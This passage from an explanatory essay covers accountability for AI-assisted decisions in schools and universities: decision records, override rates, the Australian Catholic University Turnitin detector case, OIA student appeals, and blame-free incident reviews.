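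Managers should use the results to judge the review process before they judge the staff. If counsellors catch most planted errors when they have 15 minutes per case but few when they have three, the problem is the caseload. If they miss most errors even with enough time, the school may be asking them to detect something that isn't visible in the records, and it should stop describing their review as a safeguard.

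## Records, appeals and incident reviews

Practice cases can show how often staff catch errors, but not what went wrong for a particular student. When that student complains, perhaps months later, an appeal panel has to reconstruct the decision from whatever people wrote down at the time.

### What a decision record must hold

A useful record includes the system version, the output the educator saw, the other evidence they considered, their reasons, the time they spent, and whom the institution told and when. In the invented record below, a lecturer refers a student for misconduct over an essay that an AI detector flagged.

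| Item | Entry | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Detector 3.2, installed on 4 May without a local test | The supplier's, if the update was faulty, and the manager's, for not testing it |
| Output shown | "91% AI-written", with no error rate | The designer's, if the display was misleading |
| Other evidence | Two earlier essays, and drafts that arrived on 14 May but that the lecturer did not open | The lecturer's, for ignoring the drafts |
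| Reasons | "Style differs from earlier essays" | The lecturer's, if the style is much the same |
| Time spent | 9 minutes of the 10 allowed | The manager's, for allowing too little |
| Who was told | Integrity office on 15 May, student on 30 June | The integrity office's, for the delay |

Suppose the drafts later convince the panel that the student wrote the essay. If the file contained only the lecturer's referral, the university would probably blame the lecturer. With this record, the panel can ask why the lecturer did not open the drafts. If the lecturer ran out of the allotted ten minutes, the manager who set that limit has to defend it, but a lecturer who had an hour would not have that excuse. The manager must also explain why nobody tested the update. If version 3.2 flags twice as many honest essays as version 3.1, the university can demand an explanation from the supplier.

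Records can easily omit how long a review took, but this information can show that a policy was never workable. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne student newspaper *Farrago*, an anonymous tutor said that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a thorough check for AI writing takes about two hours. But a short review is not always a bad one. A student described a misconduct hearing that lasted about five minutes and included only one question, after which the university dropped the allegation.

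*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a 2026 checklist for employers under the EU's AI Act, includes questions on how an organisation logs and traces overrides, and whether overseers can correct ordinary mistakes, such as a misread document, as well as exceptional ones. A school should log decisions that agree with the algorithm in the same way as overrides.

Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, warn that "just log everything" won't work, because evidence has to be relevant and understandable. They also want records to be tamper-evident, so that any later change leaves a trace. A lecturer who learns of an appeal may be tempted to improve the reasons they first gave for a decision, and a dated original lets the appeal panel compare the two versions.

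Records must also be searchable. When someone asked the University of East Anglia (UEA) about misconduct cases involving AI, the university could not identify them without checking files by hand. UEA's *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct* counts 453 possibly relevant investigations in 2023–24 and estimates that checking them would take ten minutes each, or 75.5 hours in total. The information may well have been in the files, but without a field for suspected AI use, the university could not easily find out whether such accusations were rising or how they ended.

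### What agreement rates reveal

Once a school logs every decision, it can calculate how often staff agree with the system, but the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 marks in each of two departments, and lecturers in each department accept 980 of them, an agreement rate of 98%. If 10 of the accepted marks are wrong in the first department and 196 in the second, the same rate reflects an accurate system in the first and lecturers who let many errors through in the second.

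To tell them apart, each department could have other markers regrade a random sample of 50 accepted scripts without seeing the software's marks. The first department would probably find one error or none, and the second about ten. Because markers often disagree, the departments should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. They should also be cautious if they find no errors, because a sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of containing none even if 6% of the accepted marks were wrong.

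Flags that counsellors dismiss in an early-warning system are especially informative because the school's help has not affected the outcome. In the illustrative school, 34% of flagged students will leave if nobody intervenes. If counsellors dismiss 100 flags and 34 of those students leave, the counsellors chose no better than chance. If only ten leave, the override rate is the same, but the counsellors evidently knew something that the software did not take into account.

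A high override rate can reflect good judgment, a bad system or a reviewer who ignores good advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about the rate at which overseers correct a model, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases, the reasons for rejecting outputs and the time spent. Whether the rate changes over time can also indicate how carefully people are reviewing. If the university knows an update made a detector less accurate, but lecturers still agree with it 98% of the time, they are probably not checking much.

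Auditing too few cases can leave people with more to review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system in which software could handle transactions alone only after audits had provided enough evidence that this was safe. On two datasets, low audit rates left almost every case with human reviewers because the evidence never became strong enough. On another, auditing 10% of cases instead of 5% reduced the share that people had to review from 27.0% to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. These percentages won't apply to schools, which see far fewer cases than fraud teams do, but a school that never checks a sample will also have no evidence for reviewing some kinds of output less closely.

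### The Australian Catholic University case

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a sensible rule on using AI detection scores, but outsiders could not tell whether staff followed it. In April 2023, soon after Turnitin released its AI detector, the university told staff that false positives were relatively rare but possible, and that a score should not be the sole evidence for an allegation. ACU's *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023) also explained that the percentage was the share of the text the tool attributed to AI. Students could not see this percentage, and staff could not yet download the report as a PDF.

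In 2024 the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that the university had regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Integrity officers had emailed students asking for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. Students said they had to prove their innocence.

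The detector marked one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. The student produced dozens of pages of evidence and asked what other evidence the university had. It sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was one reason she missed out on a job.

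The university disputes much of this account. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told the ABC that the figures were "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had sometimes been too slow, said the university no longer asked for search histories, and expressed regret for the effect on some students. She would not comment on how many students the university had wrongly accused.

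A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500 dismissed referrals, but the number of innocent students may be higher or lower. The university disputes the total, some guilty students may have had their referrals dismissed for lack of evidence, and some innocent ones may have been found responsible. Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students* (2026) later said the ABC had reported that thousands of students who had done nothing wrong were sanctioned, which is a stronger claim than Bergin's article makes.

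The two sides' figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, the other ten could have produced at most ten confirmed breaches, so there could have been no more than about 20 in total, unless some AI referrals ended in findings of a different offence. With 25 referrals dismissed, that would leave at least 55 unexplained. They may have been unresolved or have ended in some lesser finding, or the ABC's 90% may be too high. A searchable record of the evidence and outcome in each case would settle this and show whether the university dismissed every case that rested on the detector alone.

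Leah Kaufmann, an academic at the university and a vice-president of the staff union, complained that "the buck stops with the person out the front of the class". Lecturers could not switch the detector off, and the internal documents indicate that the university knew about problems with it for more than a year before switching it off. The managers who kept it running during that time should be held accountable for doing so.

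On 12 March 2025 the university announced that it would "pilot turning off" the detector from 17 March. ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) told staff that they would be unable to view the AI reports after that date. This stopped new accusations based on the score, but it may have made older ones harder to review. Unless somebody had saved the report, a student who appealed in April might have been challenging evidence that nobody at the university could open.

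### What makes an appeal meaningful

An appeal can correct an error only if someone new looks at the case, the student can see the evidence, the institution must prove its accusation, and the panel can correct similar cases. The most useful examples come from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. It published six cases involving AI on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

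An appeal needs a new reviewer because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. At Adelphi, the officer who issued the notice against Newby also rejected the appeal. But a new reviewer adds little if they don't engage with the student's arguments. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a university that gave an international student a mark of zero after a viva, an oral examination about the work. The student appealed, saying that too much time had passed to remember the assignment well and that they had thought Grammarly was permitted. The university replied that "the grounds had not been met". The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the reply showed no meaningful consideration of these points.

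That university had also shared none of its evidence before the viva. In another OIA case, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with the student's other work but did not share all the evidence it relied on, so the student could not properly comment on the differences. Although the panel had looked beyond the detector's report, as guidance usually advises, its procedure was still unfair. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

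Students must be able to understand the evidence as well as see it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the Canadian government's official assessment of its system for sorting visa applications with online discussions among applicants. The government had published a good deal about the system, but applicants still relied on one another's experiences to guess how it made decisions. Similarly, a 40-page technical description of a detector may not help a student answer an accusation based on its output.

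A full record can show that a summary is wrong, which a student would otherwise struggle to prove. One university told the OIA that an international student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. The records contained no admission of unauthorised AI use. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the allegations, although it found that the university had reasonably concluded that the student had colluded with another person.

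The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The OIA's *Casework note* places it on the university, which must show on the balance of probability that misconduct took place. Suppose a university receives 2,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and its detector flags 80% of those and 4% of the rest. It flags 160 essays written by AI and 72 written by students, so 69% of its flags are correct. As with dropout flags, that share is lower when there are fewer true cases to find. It would be about 29% if AI wrote only 40 of the essays. The university doesn't know how many students use AI, so it can't tell whether the score alone makes guilt more likely than not. Even at 69%, treating every flag as proof would punish 72 honest students.

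Reversing the burden of proof would not help all of those 72 students. If three in ten had kept no drafts, about 22 would have no easy way to prove their innocence. The OIA thinks asking for drafts can help, and a panel may reasonably consider them, but it should not treat missing drafts as proof of cheating. The panel also has to weigh whatever the student does provide. One postgraduate accused over invented references supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay, but the university could not show how it had considered them. The university offered to reconsider the case after the OIA raised concerns.

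An appeal panel also needs the power to review decisions about students who haven't appealed. Suppose a faulty update wrongly flags 40 essays and three students appeal. If the panel can correct only those three decisions, 37 errors remain. Searching the records by system version would let it find and reopen the rest. The OIA's recommendations sometimes extend beyond the student who complained. *Themes in complaints*, published by the OIA, describes a case unrelated to AI in which a tutor closed submissions before a disabled student's extended deadline. The OIA recommended an apology and £500 for the student, and a reminder to all staff who set deadlines.

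The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners about using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. In the remaining case, the student relied on a detector to argue that AI had partly written the feedback on their dissertation. The OIA sided with the university, giving more weight to the marker's account of how they had produced the feedback.

These six cases illustrate the standards, but they cannot show how often universities get such decisions wrong, because the OIA chose them for publication. The OIA says complaints about AI remain few. For complaints of all kinds, its *Annual Report 2025* records a favourable outcome for the student in 20% of closed cases. The OIA can decide only whether the university followed a fair process, not what mark a piece of work deserves.

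A small number of appeals doesn't show that a system is working well. Students may not know that they can appeal, or may fear the consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore recommends also testing whether people can use the procedure and tracking how long cases take and how often errors recur. Australia's national student ombudsman opened on 1 February 2025, after the year of referrals that the ABC investigated. It had received 1,470 complaints on all subjects by the end of June, according to the National Student Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2024-25*.

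Many universities may fall short of these standards. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found increasing reliance on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. At the University of Victoria in Canada, a new policy gives individual instructors more responsibility for misconduct decisions. The university's ombudsperson, Angus Shaw, expects this to replace hundreds of decision-makers with thousands, many of whom have never made such decisions before. Shaw wants them to give written reasons for each penalty instead of just citing the policy, according to Martlet's *UVic ombudsperson calls for clearer academic misconduct and concession decisions*.

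### Looking for causes before fault

An appeal is for deciding what should happen to the student, while an incident review is for finding out why the error occurred and how to prevent another. If reviewers begin by asking whose fault the error was, staff have a reason to say as little as possible, and the review may stop at the first person who made a mistake. At Kenwood, a review that stopped at the principal would have missed the confusing text messages.

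In the invented case of the flagged essay, the reviewer would first secure the records and establish the order of events. They would then ask what each person could see at the time, and whether a competent colleague in that position would probably have done the same. If most lecturers with ten minutes per essay also leave drafts unopened, replacing this lecturer would change nothing. The review should end with specific changes, such as a longer time limit or a test before every update, each with a named person and a date. Someone should later check whether wrongful referrals fell.

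The student should not have to wait for the investigation to finish. The university can withdraw a wrong accusation as soon as it discovers the error, even if finding the cause takes another two months.

Discipline is still appropriate when someone falsifies a record, hides known errors, retaliates against a student who complains, or knowingly ignores a reasonable rule they had the time and means to follow. Examples include a lecturer who invents a conversation with a student and a manager who suppresses a test showing that a detector is unreliable. Honest mistakes usually call for training or a change in working conditions. Someone other than the reviewer should handle discipline after the review has established the facts, so that staff can talk to the reviewer without feeling that they are already at a disciplinary hearing.

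A drawback of this separation is that the student may never learn what staff admitted if the university promises to keep interviews confidential. A reasonable compromise is to protect candid remarks made to the reviewer, but give the student the decision record and the review's findings. Staff who lie to the reviewer should lose that protection.

It is uncertain how well such reviews would work in education. Albiston and colleagues suggest that software developers could learn from fields where accountability has worked well, and mention aircraft flight recorders. But they leave open what kinds of enforcement could replace "blame and sanction" with "dialogue and assistance". A school may also have to ask a deputy head from a neighbouring school to investigate, whereas airlines have professional investigators.

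### When records replace answers

Better records could weaken accountability if institutions come to treat them as sufficient. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct a decision and check that people followed the procedure, from accountability, which requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. In Heilbrunn's example of a rejected job applicant, the recruiter, the software company, the engineers and the managers can each explain their own part, but nobody can answer for the whole decision.

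Albiston and colleagues describe a related problem, symbolic compliance, in which an organisation's practices don't match its public claims or audit reports. As more organisations adopt the same symbols, those symbols can come to define what accountability means. A university might require lecturers to tick a box marked "other evidence considered" and then count the ticks as proof that nobody relies on the detector alone.

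Heilbrunn's distinction is valuable, but the paper also argues that as organisations get better at auditing decisions, it becomes harder to find anyone who can take responsibility for them. It supports this with philosophy and hypothetical examples, not data. The OIA's cases suggest the opposite. The viva transcript made it harder for the university to avoid answering for its panel's mistake, and other decisions were harder to defend because reasons were missing. But the transcript helped the student only because an outside body read it and could ask the university to reconsider.

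A university can address much of the criticism by naming one person, such as the dean, who must answer to the student for the whole decision. The forum should ask both whether staff followed the procedure and whether the decision was right. If a student asks why nobody opened the drafts, it would not be acceptable to reply that the lecturer completed the form.

Heilbrunn also wants managers to remain able, and expected, to question recommendations and the assumptions behind them. A school board could test this by asking the principal to explain, without a prepared report, why the early-warning cut-off is where it is and what would persuade them to move it. A principal who can say only that the supplier recommended the cut-off and the district approved it cannot account for the decision, even if it can be audited.

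Keeping records short would also help. If a counsellor needed five minutes to complete a record for each of the 410 flags in the illustrative school, the records would take about 34 hours that could go to students. The software can fill in the version, output and times automatically. A one-line reason is enough for an invitation to a friendly chat, while a misconduct finding justifies a full record. The school should stop collecting an item if nobody can name a question it would help a forum to answer.
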